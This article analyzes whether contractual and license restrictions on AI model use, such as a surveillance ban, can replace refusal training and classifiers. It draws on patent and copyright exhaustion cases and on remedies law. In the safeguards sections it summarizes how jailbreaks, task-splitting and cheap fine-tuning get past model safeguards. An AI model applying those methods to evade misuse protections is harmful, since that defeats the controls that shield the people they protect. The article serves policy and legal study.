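# Can contractual use restrictions replace behavioral safeguards in AI models?

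## What use restrictions and behavioral safeguards each do

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models try to prevent certain uses of them in two ways. A use restriction is a term in a contract or license that forbids certain uses of a model. A behavioral safeguard is a technical measure that makes the model refuse such uses, or makes the system around it block or flag them. Most large developers use both. Whether a use restriction is enough on its own became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) disagreed over limits that Anthropic could write into an agreement but could not monitor on classified networks.

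Mass surveillance was one of the uses at issue in that dispute. A developer that doesn't want its model used for this can prohibit it in its customers' contracts. It can also train the model to refuse requests to track people, and scan incoming requests for signs of tracking. Neither approach is universal. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the rules of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct prohibitions, but only seven developers had one on surveillance.

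### Restrictions in contracts and licenses

A contract is a set of promises that courts will enforce between the parties who made them. A license is permission to do something, such as copy someone's software, that a copyright, patent, or other intellectual property right would otherwise forbid. One document often contains both, and it then matters whether a limit on use is part of the permission (a condition) or a promise that accompanies it (a covenant).

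The license part of a use restriction may not be enforceable for AI models. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that copyright probably does not cover a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output for a given input. If that is right, a developer may have nothing to license and would have to rely on contract claims, which some courts may not allow either.

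Developers usually collect their restrictions in an acceptable use policy. As Klyman explains, the policy binds users because the developer's terms of service or license incorporates it. A model card, the document developers publish with a model to describe it, may also list unsuitable uses, but contracts and licenses generally do not refer to the card, so its list does not bind users.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has one of the more detailed surveillance clauses. Users may not "target or track a person or their property without that person's consent", whether by monitoring the person's location, communications or associations in real time or by analyzing data collected earlier. They also may not build tools for that purpose. The clause allows fraud screening that account holders have agreed to, journalism, and analysis of aggregated or anonymized data. It applies to everyone who submits inputs,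 including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or another company's app. A companion page, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, extends the ban to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

A developer can enforce a use restriction only after the forbidden use has begun. It must first discover the use and conclude that it breaks the policy. It can then warn the user, cut off access, or go to court, where a judge decides whether the user agreed to the term, whether the term is enforceable, whether the user broke it, and what the developer can recover.

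The prospect of enforcement can still change behavior beforehand. Klyman expects companies to mostly comply because they avoid legal risk, but doubts that policies do much to change how the average individual behaves, and notes that most users don't want to generate prohibited content anyway. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, even where misuse was obvious. Developers had instead closed accounts, which requires control over access to the model as well as a contract.

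### Safeguards in and around the model

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a simple way to turn a use restriction into a safeguard requirement. A developer takes a rule from its usage policy, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks, and rewrites it as a requirement that safeguards prevent that use. The rule covers what people may not do, while the requirement is an engineering target, so a tester can measure how far the system falls short of it.

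A safety stack is the set of safeguards that a developer runs around a deployed model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a hypothetical developer. New users must pass an identity check, which makes it harder to return under another name after a ban. An input classifier, which is a separate model, scores each request for prohibited content, and rejects and logs those that score badly. Other requests reach the main model, which is trained to refuse certain kinds of help. An output classifier then reads the request and the answer together and can block the answer. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In the worst cases, a human reviews the log and reports the user to the authorities. The developer also pays outsiders for jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards)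 and retrains the model and the classifiers on them every 24 hours.

Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers can get through this stack, so they propose measuring how long it takes. They would hire people to attack it, record how many hours each attacker needs to get a given number of harmful requests answered, and compare that with the time a real wrongdoer would be willing to spend. They have in mind a novice with less than $30,000. A security agency that wants to monitor a population has far more patience and money, so a stack that passes this test could still fail against it.

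Determined attackers do get past behavioral safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but also describes a crowdsourced project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. One technique is to split a forbidden task into steps that each look innocent. Customization can also remove safeguards: Henderson and Lemley cite research that used OpenAI's own customization service to produce a version of ChatGPT with no guardrails, with less than a dollar's worth of further training.

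Surveillance is also hard to prevent with measures that judge requests one at a time, because the harm often depends on the project a request serves rather than its wording. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. Similarly, a request to summarize a thousand social media posts could come from a market researcher or a secret police force.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes the banning of several users with apparent ties to Chinese government entities. One had asked ChatGPT for project plans and promotional material for a tool to scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another had asked for a proposal for a system that would check transport bookings against police records and warn of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. Neither had used ChatGPT for the monitoring itself, and OpenAI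 could not establish whether anyone had used the tools. The bans show that a developer can detect planning for surveillance on its own service, but not that it stopped any surveillance.

A refusal, like a contractual use restriction, covers only one developer's models. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work. A refusal keeps the developer's own model out of the operation, but the operator can still try another.

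Use restrictions and behavioral safeguards seldom apply to exactly the same uses. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though the developers' terms prohibited such use. Safeguards can also block uses that the terms allow. Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have violated its policy, and lets users in some fields, including cybersecurity and the life sciences, apply for adjusted safeguards.

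### Three ways to deliver a model

Which of these tools a developer can use depends on where the model runs. It may run as a service on servers that the developer or its cloud partner operates, or as a copy inside a customer's closed network, which the developer cannot see into. Or it may be an open-weight model, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download.

| Tool | Hosted service | Copy in a closed network | Downloadable weights |
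|---|---|---|---|
| Contract or license | Binds the customer | Binds the customer | Binds at most those who accept the terms |
| Refusal training | Works, and the developer can update it | Comes with the copy | Comes with the weights, but users can train it away |
| Classifiers | Developer runs them | Work only if the customer runs them | Work only if the user runs them |
| Account monitoring and suspension | Available to the developer | In the customer's hands | None |

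A developer that offers its model as a hosted service has every tool for enforcing use restrictions, though monitoring reduces customers' privacy because it means examining material that may be confidential. The developer can also act quickly, without a lawsuit. In January 2024 OpenAI banned the account of an outside developer who had used its model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, then a candidate for US president, on behalf of a political action committee.

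A closed network removes most of a developer's ability to monitor use and enforce its policy. In the Anthropic dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), called the usage policy for the department's work "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic could neither enforce it by technical means nor see directly how the department used the model. That phrase describes how Anthropic's policy operated there, but it doesn't apply to every closed deployment, because refusal training can survive the move into a closed network. A customer and a developer could also agree to install classifiers, though the developer would depend on the customer to keep them running and report the results.

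*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the controls a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights: deciding who gets access, checking users' identities, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and withdrawing a release that turns out badly. Safety training stays in the weights, but further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo it. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data lasts longer because users can't reactivate a capability the model never learned, though they can still supply the missing information later. Data filtering helps with specialized knowledge such as weapons biology, but much less with surveillance, which relies on ordinary skills like summarizing text and matching records.

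Open-weight developers nevertheless tend to write longer lists of prohibitions, averaging 24.5 prohibited uses in Klyman's sample against 20 for developers that kept their weights private. Klyman suggests that a prohibition may burden a developer less when the developer has little ability to enforce it. The gap could also arise because some open developers use standardized licenses with long lists, and because the comparison leaves out the many open developers that have no policy at all.

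### What counts as a substitute

A use restriction can replace a safeguard only if it does the same job when the safeguard is absent. That is a stricter requirement than being a useful addition, as when a written policy gives a developer clear grounds for closing an account that its classifiers have flagged. Hosted services are therefore poor evidence that contracts can stand alone. Anthropic, for instance, enforces its policy through a team that runs detection and monitoring, so any success the policy has there is partly due to the safeguards. Closed networks and downloadable weights are a harder test because much of the technical protection is gone.

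The work itself divides into five tests.

- Does the measure prevent the use? A contract does so only by making the user unwilling to break it. A safeguard can stop a user who is perfectly willing, if the user lacks the skill or time to get around it.
- Does anyone detect a violation? A contract has no means of detection built in. It can give the developer a right to logs or audits, but somebody must then collect the logs and read them.
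- Who decides whether a use is prohibited? Klyman observes that developers alone decide what their standard policies allow. A powerful customer may insist on making that judgment itself, and a court may have the last word. The answer matters because the boundaries are unclear: an analyst running a model over anonymized location records may be within Anthropic's exception until the analysis singles out a person. With a classifier the developer settles such cases in advance, when it chooses what to block, and sometimes settles them wrongly.
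- What remedy follows? The developer may suspend the user, claim money, or ask a court for an order to stop. Suspension is quick but requires control over access, which a developer lacks once a customer holds its own working copy. Money does not give people back their privacy.
- Does the limit survive a transfer? Models pass from contractors to subcontractors, from one agency to another, and from one downloader to the next. Henderson and Lemley stress that terms of use bind at most the parties who dealt with the developer, and that they do not travel with the model's output: someone who finds that output online has promised nothing. Refusal training does travel with the weights, but so does its removal, since one skilled user can strip it out and pass the altered copy to thousands of others.

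Developers can try to fix the transfer problem with a flow-down clause, which requires a customer to impose the same restrictions on anyone it supplies or hires. Each new recipient then makes its own promise. This works only if every party passes the terms on, and the developer may have no contract with the final recipient or even know that it exists.

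## Patent and copyright cases on whether a limit on use follows the product

A contract normally binds only the parties who made it, a rule lawyers call privity. If a customer breaks its promise by giving a model to someone else, the developer can sue the customer, but not the new holder, for breach of contract.

A developer can get around privity if the new holder accepts the developer's terms directly, or if the new holder's contract with the customer gives the developer a right to enforce them. An outsider who deliberately brings about a breach may also be liable for interfering with the contract.

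A patent or a copyright, by contrast, can be enforced even against people who have never dealt with its owner. A patent owner can exclude others from making, using or selling an invention, and a copyright owner controls the copying and distribution of a work. A developer that wants its restrictions to bind strangers therefore has good reason to base them on one of these rights. The main American cases involve amplifiers, computer chips, printer cartridges and design software rather than AI models, but in each the court had to decide how much control an owner keeps after a product has left its hands.

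### Amplifiers for the home, sold to theaters

In the 1930s the American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) owned patents on vacuum-tube amplifiers, which worked in both home radios and movie theaters. Two AT&T subsidiaries had exclusive licenses for the theater market. About fifty manufacturers had licenses for the home market, and one of them, the American Transformer Company, could sell amplifiers "only for radio amateur reception, radio experimental reception and radio broadcast reception". This limit is a field-of-use restriction, a license term that permits use of an invention only for stated purposes.

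American Transformer nevertheless sold amplifiers to General Talking Pictures, which leased them to theaters. Both companies knew that the license didn't allow this. As its license required, American Transformer attached a notice limiting the amplifiers to radio reception, but both companies intended to ignore it. AT&T and its subsidiaries sued General Talking Pictures.

The patent owners won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Talking Pictures Corp. v. Western Electric Co.* (1938). Justice Butler described a license like American Transformer's as a mere waiver of the patent owner's right to sue. AT&T had waived that right only for home amplifiers, so American Transformer infringed the patents when it sold amplifiers for theaters. General Talking Pictures infringed by leasing out equipment that it knew came from an unauthorized sale. The Court reheard the case and reached the same result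 in November 1938. Justice Brandeis wrote for the majority that General Talking Pictures was no better off than if it had built the amplifiers itself without a license.

General Talking Pictures had asked the Court whether a patent owner can restrict what people do with a product they bought "in the ordinary channels of trade", and whether a notice on the product is enough to bind them. Brandeis declined to answer because the company had knowingly bought from an unauthorized seller, and so was not an ordinary customer. The ruling therefore leaves some doubt about whether a buyer who doesn't know of the limit is liable. Brandeis wrote that a sale outside the license has the same effect as a sale with no license at all, which suggests that such a buyer would be liable, since people can infringe a patent in good faith. But he also relied on the company's knowledge when he explained why it was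 liable.

Justice Black dissented both times. He thought AT&T had a contract dispute with American Transformer and should have sued that company, because General Talking Pictures was not a party to the license. He also pointed out that the amplifiers were a standard type, suited equally to homes and theaters, so only the parties' intentions separated a lawful sale from an infringing one. He did not see how the two companies' state of mind at the time of sale could have made them infringers if the buyer had later changed its mind and never put the amplifiers in a theater. His objection fits a general-purpose AI model well, because nothing in the file distinguishes a copy meant for a hospital from one meant for a police force.

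### When a sale ends the patent owner's control

American Transformer's sales were unauthorized. When a patent owner instead sells an item, or authorizes someone else to sell it, the owner's patent rights in that item end under a rule called exhaustion. The buyer can then use, repair and resell the item without fear of an infringement suit.

LG Electronics licensed a group of computer patents to Intel and tried to keep some control through careful drafting. Intel could make and sell chips that used the patents, but the license stated that it gave no one else permission to combine those chips with other companies' parts. A separate agreement required Intel to warn its customers of this limit. Quanta, a computer manufacturer, received the warning but built computers from Intel chips and non-Intel parts anyway, and LG sued it for infringement.

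Justice Thomas (2008), in *Quanta Computer, Inc. v. LG Electronics, Inc.*, held that Intel's sales of chips had exhausted LG's patents. LG had argued that exhaustion could not apply to method patents because a method cannot be sold like a machine. Thomas answered that a product can embody a method, and that selling the product then exhausts the patent. Otherwise, a patent drafter could avoid exhaustion by describing a machine as a series of steps. The chips sufficiently embodied LG's patents because they contained everything inventive about them and had no reasonable use except in computers that practiced the patents. The same reasoning could apply to the sale of a copy of an AI model that carries out a patented method.

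LG also relied on *General Talking Pictures*, but its license was structured differently. American Transformer had no right to sell amplifiers for theaters, whereas Intel could sell its chips to anyone, including customers who planned to combine them with other parts. LG's disclaimer and warning addressed what customers did with the chips after buying them, and Intel's right to sell did not depend on either. A patent owner that wants to use the 1938 rule must therefore limit the licensee's own right to supply the product, because giving the buyer notice is not enough.

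The Supreme Court went further in *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017). Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount of about 20 percent to customers who agreed to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. It put a microchip in each of these cartridges to prevent reuse. Other companies acquired the empty cartridges, defeated the chips, then refilled and sold the cartridges. These companies had not signed Lexmark's agreement, so Lexmark sued them for patent infringement.

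The appeals court sided with Lexmark. It treated a patent as a bundle of rights and reasoned that a seller could keep some of them, such as the right to reuse the cartridge. Chief Justice Roberts rejected this view. He reasoned that people who buy a cartridge may use it because they own it, not because a patent gives them permission. A patent adds only a power to exclude others, and a sale uses up that power, so the seller has nothing left to hold back. Roberts gave the example of a shop that repairs used cars, which could not operate if the maker of every part might sue over what happened to the part after its first sale.

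Lexmark could still sue a customer who broke a contract to return a cartridge by selling it to a refiller, but it could not sue the refiller for patent infringement. The microchip restricted everyone who had a cartridge, whether or not they had signed a contract, until refillers found a way around it. In much the same way, refusal training restricts anyone who has a model's weights until someone finds a way around it.

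Roberts also preserved the rule for licensees who sell outside their license. In his hypothetical, a computer developer licenses a manufacturer to sell its patented machines for noncommercial use only. If the manufacturer knowingly sells one for business use, it infringes the patent. If it follows the license and makes each customer sign a promise not to use the computer for business, the sale is authorized and exhausts the patent. If a customer later breaks that promise, the manufacturer has a contract claim against the customer, but no one has a patent claim.

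This weakens flow-down clauses in patent licenses, which require a licensee to pass a restriction on to its customers. A licensee that does so makes an authorized sale, which ends the owner's patent rights in that item. The owner then has only whatever claims the contracts provide, and the customer's promise may be enforceable only by the licensee who obtained it.

The 1938 rule still helps patent owners who limit whom a licensee can supply. Oblon's *License Terms Can Limit Extent of Patent Exhaustion* describes Chrimar's suit against Alcatel-Lucent, which argued that it had bought from a licensed supplier and that the sales had exhausted Chrimar's patents. The magistrate judge relied on the distinction Roberts had drawn between *General Talking Pictures* and *Lexmark*.

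A patent owner might also try to avoid exhaustion by licensing its products instead of selling them. Roberts reasoned that a license, unlike a sale, does not transfer ownership of a product, so the patent owner can grant as many or as few rights as it likes. Finnegan (2017), a law firm's commentary on the ruling, suggests licensing products to customers as one way to keep control, but notes that parties often dispute whether a software "license" is really a sale.

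### Copyright and the difference between a license and a sale

Copyright's version of exhaustion, the first sale doctrine, lets the owner of a lawfully made copy, such as a book, resell it without the copyright owner's permission. The doctrine does not cover someone who only holds the copy under a license. Software companies usually describe their customers as licensees, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, had to decide when that description is correct.

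In 1999, Autodesk licensed ten copies of AutoCAD, its drawing software for architects and engineers, to a firm called Cardwell/Thomas & Associates. The firm later bought upgrades for $495 each instead of paying $3,750 for new licenses, and in return had to destroy the old copies. Instead, it sold some of them, with their activation codes, to Timothy Vernor, who resold software on eBay. Vernor knew that Autodesk had a license agreement, but he had never accepted it or installed the program, and he thought it didn't bind him.

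Judge Callahan (2010), in *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc*, ruled that Vernor had infringed Autodesk's copyright. Under her test, software users are licensees rather than owners of their copies if the copyright owner:

- states that it is granting them a license;
- significantly restricts their ability to transfer the software; and
- imposes notable restrictions on how they use it.

Autodesk had done all of this. Under its agreement, Autodesk kept ownership of every copy, and customers could not transfer a copy without its consent, modify the program, or use it outside the Western Hemisphere. Cardwell/Thomas was therefore a licensee and could not transfer ownership to Vernor, who in turn could not transfer it to his buyers. Each resale infringed Autodesk's right to control distribution.

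The ruling also affected the people who bought from Vernor. A computer has to copy a program to install and run it. The Copyright Act allows the owner of a copy to do this, while licensees depend on their license for permission. Vernor's buyers neither owned their copies nor had a license, so they would infringe whenever they installed AutoCAD. Callahan did not ask whether they knew about Autodesk's terms. If Autodesk had sold the original copies to Cardwell/Thomas, that firm's resale would have been only a breach of contract, and Vernor and his buyers would have been safe from a copyright claim.

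By licensing its software, Autodesk kept the kind of control over use and resale that Lexmark lost when it sold its cartridges, and much of the difference came from the wording of Autodesk's agreement. eBay, the American Library Association and other critics argued that this result could eliminate the market for used software and that book publishers might adopt similar licenses. Autodesk replied that licensing allowed it to charge students less than businesses. Callahan called these serious arguments but considered herself bound by earlier decisions. She also sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether Autodesk had misused its copyright, a defense that can prevent an owner from enforcing it.

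The line between a license and a sale is unclear. In 1977, the Ninth Circuit considered a print of the film *Camelot* that Warner Brothers had supplied at cost to the actress Vanessa Redgrave. She could not sell it, copy it or show it publicly, yet the court thought the deal strongly resembled a sale. Other courts may draw the line elsewhere. The Federal Circuit, for example, had rejected the idea that licensees are never owners, although Callahan saw no conflict with her own ruling.

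The distinction between owning and licensing a copy may matter less for AI models than it did for boxed software. The first sale doctrine lets owners dispose of the particular copy they own. Internet Cases' *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), a legal blog post from the day of the ruling, observed that the doctrine concerns physical copies, which were already losing importance as software moved online. Someone who sends a file of model weights over the internet creates another copy and usually keeps the original, so even an outright owner of the file would probably need permission. With a hosted model, the customer never receives a copy of the weights.

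### Medical weights used for surveillance

Suppose company A licenses a model's weights to company B for medical use only. B passes them to company C, which uses them for surveillance. A's legal options depend on which rights it has.

If A has a patent on a method that the model carries out whenever it runs, its license should limit B's right to supply the model as well as B's own use. Under such a license, B infringes if it supplies C for surveillance, as American Transformer did by selling outside its license. C also infringes if it knew of the limit. If C didn't know, A can cite Roberts's statement that an unauthorized sale cannot exhaust a patent. C can reply that, in the same opinion, Roberts said the buyer in the 1938 case was liable only because it took part in the seller's infringement.

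A's patent is less useful if C changes its plans later. Suppose C makes hospital software and B sells it a copy of the weights for that purpose, as the license allows. A year later C starts using the copy for surveillance. B's sale complied with its license, so A's patent rights in that copy are exhausted, even if C had promised B to use it only for medicine. A might still object if C makes more copies, because exhaustion applies only to the item sold.

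A copyright could give A a stronger claim against strangers, though it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights. If A's license prohibits transfers and limits B to medical use, B is probably a licensee under the *Vernor* test. B would then infringe by distributing the weights, and C would infringe by loading them, even if C had never heard of A. If someone posted the weights online, A could also use its copyright to ask the hosting site to remove them, without filing a lawsuit. Autodesk repeatedly asked eBay to remove Vernor's listings, but eBay restored them after he objected and Autodesk failed to respond.

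C infringes because B had no right to give it the weights, not because C uses them for surveillance. A hospital that got the weights from B and used them to read X-rays would infringe too. A's control over strangers comes from the ban on transfers. If A allows people to pass the weights on, as developers of open-weight models do, C may have its own license, and A would have to show that surveillance falls outside that license.

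With only a contract, A can enforce the limit only against B. But B has not carried out any surveillance, and if it promised only to limit its own use, it may not have broken its promise. A needs a clause that also forbids B to supply the weights for other purposes. Even a patent license limited to one field may not include a promise to stay within it. Mondaq (2018) describes a dispute between two semiconductor companies in which MACOM admitted infringing Infineon's patents by selling products outside its licensed field. Infineon treated this as a breach and terminated the license, but a court granted MACOM a preliminary injunction. Selling outside the licensed field infringes the patent, but it breaches the contract only if the licensee also promised not to do so.

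A has no contract claim against C unless one of the exceptions to privity applies. (If B and C are agencies of the same government, it may be unclear whether C is a stranger to the contract at all.)

| A's right | Claim against B | Claim against C if it knew of the limit | Claim against C if it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent, with a limit on B's right to supply | Infringement | Infringement | Arguable |
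| Copyright, with a ban on transfers | Infringement | Infringement | Infringement |
| Contract only | Breach, if B promised not to supply the weights for other uses | None, unless C caused the breach or accepted the terms | None |

A can use these claims only if it finds out what happened. Vernor advertised his copies on a public website, and Autodesk could compare serial numbers with its customer records. C can run a surveillance system on its own servers without advertising it, and A may never learn that B gave C the weights. Autodesk's activation codes did not prevent the transfer, because a customer could reuse a code on other computers without telling Autodesk.

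A court would also have to decide what the license means by medical use. Nobody in *General Talking Pictures* disputed the boundary between a home radio and a movie theater, because it was clear. But if a health department used the model to trace the contacts of infected people, it could call the work medicine, while the people it traced might call it surveillance.

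## What a licensor can recover after a breach, from Jacobsen v. Katzer to Bitmanagement v. United States

If a customer uses a model for something the license forbids, the developer's legal remedies depend heavily on whether the restriction is a condition of the permission or a covenant, which is a promise that accompanies it. Breaking a condition may infringe the developer's copyright, but a customer who breaks a covenant still holds a license, so the developer can sue only for breach of contract.

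Copyright claims are usually worth more than contract claims. The Ninth Circuit listed the differences in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). Contract damages generally cover only the loss the breach caused. A copyright owner can claim its losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages, which can reach $150,000 per work and require no proof of loss. It can also ask for an injunction (a court order to stop), the seizure of infringing copies, and its legal fees. As in *Vernor*, it can pursue people who never signed anything.

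### Model trains and missing notices

Robert Jacobsen led a group of hobbyists who wrote free software for controlling model trains. They released it under the Artistic License, an open-source license that lets anyone copy, change and share the code on certain terms. Matthew Katzer, who sold commercial software for model trains, copied some of the group's files into his product. He broke two of the license's terms by leaving out the licensing information and not describing how he had changed the files (Stanford CIS, 2008).

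In 2007 the trial court refused to order Katzer to stop while the case went on. It considered the license "intentionally broad" and thought he had at most broken a contract. The dispute had begun over patents, so the appeal went to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent cases from all over the country.

In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the Federal Circuit disagreed with the trial court. The license stated the "conditions" for copying and gave permission "provided that" users met them. Filewrapper, an intellectual property blog, notes that California contract law treats "provided that" as the language of a condition. If Jacobsen's account was right, Katzer had copied without permission, and Jacobsen could sue for copyright infringement.

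Winning that point did not get Jacobsen the injunction he had asked for. When he first asked, courts in the Ninth Circuit presumed that infringement caused irreparable harm. The Supreme Court later required proof that such harm was likely, and in January 2009 Judge Jeffrey White found that Jacobsen had not provided it. That December, White ruled that Jacobsen could collect damages even though he gave the software away. According to LinuxInsider, White also found that Katzer had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) by removing the attribution and copyright information.

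Jacobsen and Katzer settled in February 2010. Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 over 18 months and accepted a permanent injunction against misusing the software. They also agreed to take future disputes to mediation or arbitration (Proskauer, *Landmark Open Source Lawsuit Ends with Settlement*, 2010). Meeker's *Jacobsen v. Katzer Settled* (2010) observed that the harm from breaking a permissive license like this one is essentially the missing notices, and that the court still had to find enough harm to justify a remedy. Because the parties settled, no court decided how much the missing notices were worth.

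### Game bots and the last ten pages of a book

World of Warcraft, an online game made by Blizzard, had ten million subscribers in 2010. Michael Donnelly wrote Glider, a bot that played the early levels while its user was away, and his company MDY sold 120,000 licenses for it. Blizzard's terms of use prohibited bots, and Blizzard argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright and that MDY was liable for helping them. The trial court agreed and entered a judgment of $6.5 million on this and Blizzard's other claims.

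Blizzard's theory relied on the copy that a computer makes in its temporary memory whenever it runs a program. Like the AutoCAD users in *Vernor*, players were licensees and needed permission to make that copy. If the permission excludes bots, anyone who plays with a bot makes an unlicensed copy.

Callahan rejected this theory for two reasons. One was that the section containing the ban, "Limitations on Your Use of the Service", did not make the license depend on obeying the ban. Courts prefer to read an unclear term as a covenant, because a person who fails a condition can lose everything the contract gave them.

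Her other reason would apply even to a carefully worded condition. She held that breaking a license term infringes copyright only if the term has a "nexus" to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to copy, distribute or adapt the work, and Glider neither copied nor altered the game.

Callahan quoted an earlier court's example of a license that lets someone make one copy of a book but not read the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes the copyright, but one who makes a single copy and reads to the end only breaches the contract, because copyright does not cover reading. She said failure to pay might be an exception, since payment is connected to every commercial license.

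*Ninth Circuit's Mixed Opinion in Glider/WoW Bot Case* (2010), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, criticizes this rule for drastically narrowing infringement claims and raises the question of how it fits with *Jacobsen*. The two rulings are probably compatible, because Katzer broke his license while modifying and distributing the code, acts that copyright controls, whereas a Glider user made the same temporary copy as every other player.

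Blizzard still won part of the case because it had built a technical safeguard, a program called Warden that scanned players' computers for bots and disconnected anyone running one. MDY redesigned Glider to avoid detection, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable under the DMCA for selling a tool that got around Warden, even though MDY had signed nothing that made it responsible for what its customers did. The court sent Blizzard's separate claim that MDY had interfered with its contracts back for trial. An AI developer might bring a similar DMCA claim against someone who sells tools for bypassing its access controls, but only if those controls protect a copyrighted work.

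### Writing a surveillance ban as a condition

A ban on mass surveillance looks much more like the ban on bots in *MDY* than like the notice requirements in *Jacobsen*. A police agency that runs a model on its own servers copies the weights into memory the same way whether it is summarizing a training manual or a thousand people's private messages. So under *MDY*, an agency that breaks the ban has breached a contract but has not infringed a copyright.

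Better drafting would solve only part of this problem. The developer could grant the license "provided that" the customer does not carry out mass surveillance, which would make the term read like a condition, but the term would still have no connection to an exclusive right. Callahan wrote that if such wording were enough, a software company could turn "any disfavored conduct" into infringement by conditioning the license on it.

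Courts outside the Ninth Circuit could take a different view, but the developer would still have to persuade them that copyright protects weights at all, which Henderson and Lemley doubt. If the developer hosts the model, the customer never copies the weights, so the developer has no basis for a copyright claim over them.

The developer would be in a stronger position if it limited the copying itself. It could license the weights for installation only on a hospital network, or forbid the customer to train them further. A customer that then installed the model on an intelligence unit's servers would have made a copy outside the license. These limits would not cover surveillance that the customer ran on the approved machines with the unmodified model.

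Copyright doesn't restrict spying, which makes a surveillance ban hard to enforce through copyright but helps the contract claim. Under a rule called preemption, federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that merely duplicate it, including some contract claims. Judge White dismissed Jacobsen's contract claim on this ground in 2009. A court has less reason to find that a claim for breaking a promise not to spy on people duplicates copyright.

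### Damages, injunctions and termination

The usual measure for breach of contract is expectation damages, which aim to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Suppose a customer pays $2 million a year for a model, promises not to use it for surveillance, and then does. The developer has received the same $2 million it would have received if the customer had kept its promise, so it has no lost payment to recover. The harm fell on the people the customer watched, who are not parties to the developer's lawsuit.

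The developer might have losses of its own, such as customers who leave after the breach becomes public. It would have to prove the amount with reasonable certainty and show that the breaching customer could have foreseen such a loss when it signed. Blizzard was in a better position to prove its losses because bots cost it money directly. It spent $940,000 a year responding to complaints about them and had evidence of lost subscriptions.

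A court could instead award the fee the developer would have charged to allow surveillance. But a developer that bans surveillance on principle has no such fee. If a court invents one, the customer has in effect bought the use the developer refused to sell.

The parties can avoid some of this by agreeing in advance on liquidated damages, a fixed sum payable on breach. American courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss, and they allow more leeway in the estimate when the loss is hard to prove. They won't enforce a sum that functions as a penalty. The estimate has to reflect the developer's own loss rather than the public's, so a figure large enough to deter a wealthy customer may look like a penalty.

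A developer may care more about stopping the use than about being paid for it. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court required a party seeking a permanent injunction to show that:

- it has suffered an irreparable injury;
- money and other legal remedies cannot make up for that injury;
- the balance of hardships between the two sides favors an injunction; and
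- an injunction would not harm the public interest.

The difficulty of pricing the developer's loss helps its case for an injunction, since it suggests that money is not enough. But the developer must still show an injury of its own. A court would consider harm to the people under surveillance mainly as part of the public interest, and a customer working for a security agency would have its own public-interest arguments. If the developer gets an injunction, the customer risks fines for contempt of court, which deter more strongly than an unpredictable damages award.

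The developer can also terminate the license, often without going to court. Blizzard's terms let it do this whenever a player broke a rule, and the player then had to delete the game. Blizzard could enforce termination because players had to connect to its servers, but a customer with its own copy of a model can keep running it after termination.

After termination, however, a customer that continues to run the model is copying the weights without permission. The developer can then sue for infringement, if copyright protects the weights, even though the surveillance itself broke only a covenant. A clear right to terminate may therefore be more useful to a developer than calling the surveillance ban a condition. But if the developer terminates and a court later decides that the customer's work was not mass surveillance, the developer may itself have breached the contract.

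### Whether outsiders can enforce a license

The people harmed by a forbidden use might have a stronger reason to sue than the developer does. They may be able to enforce the contract as third-party beneficiaries if its parties meant it to benefit them.

The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, is testing this idea against the television maker Vizio. According to the law firm Baker Botts, SFC bought a Vizio television in 2018 and found that it contained software under the GNU General Public License, version 2. This license requires a company that distributes the software to provide or offer its source code, the human-readable version that programmers edit. SFC considered Vizio's responses to its requests inadequate and sued in 2021 as a customer, arguing that the license exists partly for the benefit of people who receive the software. SFC had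 not written the software and claimed no copyright in it.

The law firm DLA Piper (2024) reports that a California court ruled in December 2023 that copyright law did not preempt SFC's contract claim, and let the case continue. In *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025), Judge Sandy Leal of the Orange County Superior Court sided with Vizio on a narrower point, holding that the license did not oblige it to help buyers reinstall modified software in a way that kept the television working properly. She left for trial the larger question of whether buyers can sue at all. Torque News' *TV Open Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard* gave the trial dates as August 10–19, 2026.

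In *The Story of the Vizio Lawsuit*, a 2026 conference talk, SFC explained that it wants specific performance, an order requiring Vizio to do what it promised, rather than money. SFC therefore avoids having to put a price on its loss. This remedy suits a duty to hand something over, but a duty to refrain from surveillance is harder to enforce this way because a court has to keep checking that the customer complies.

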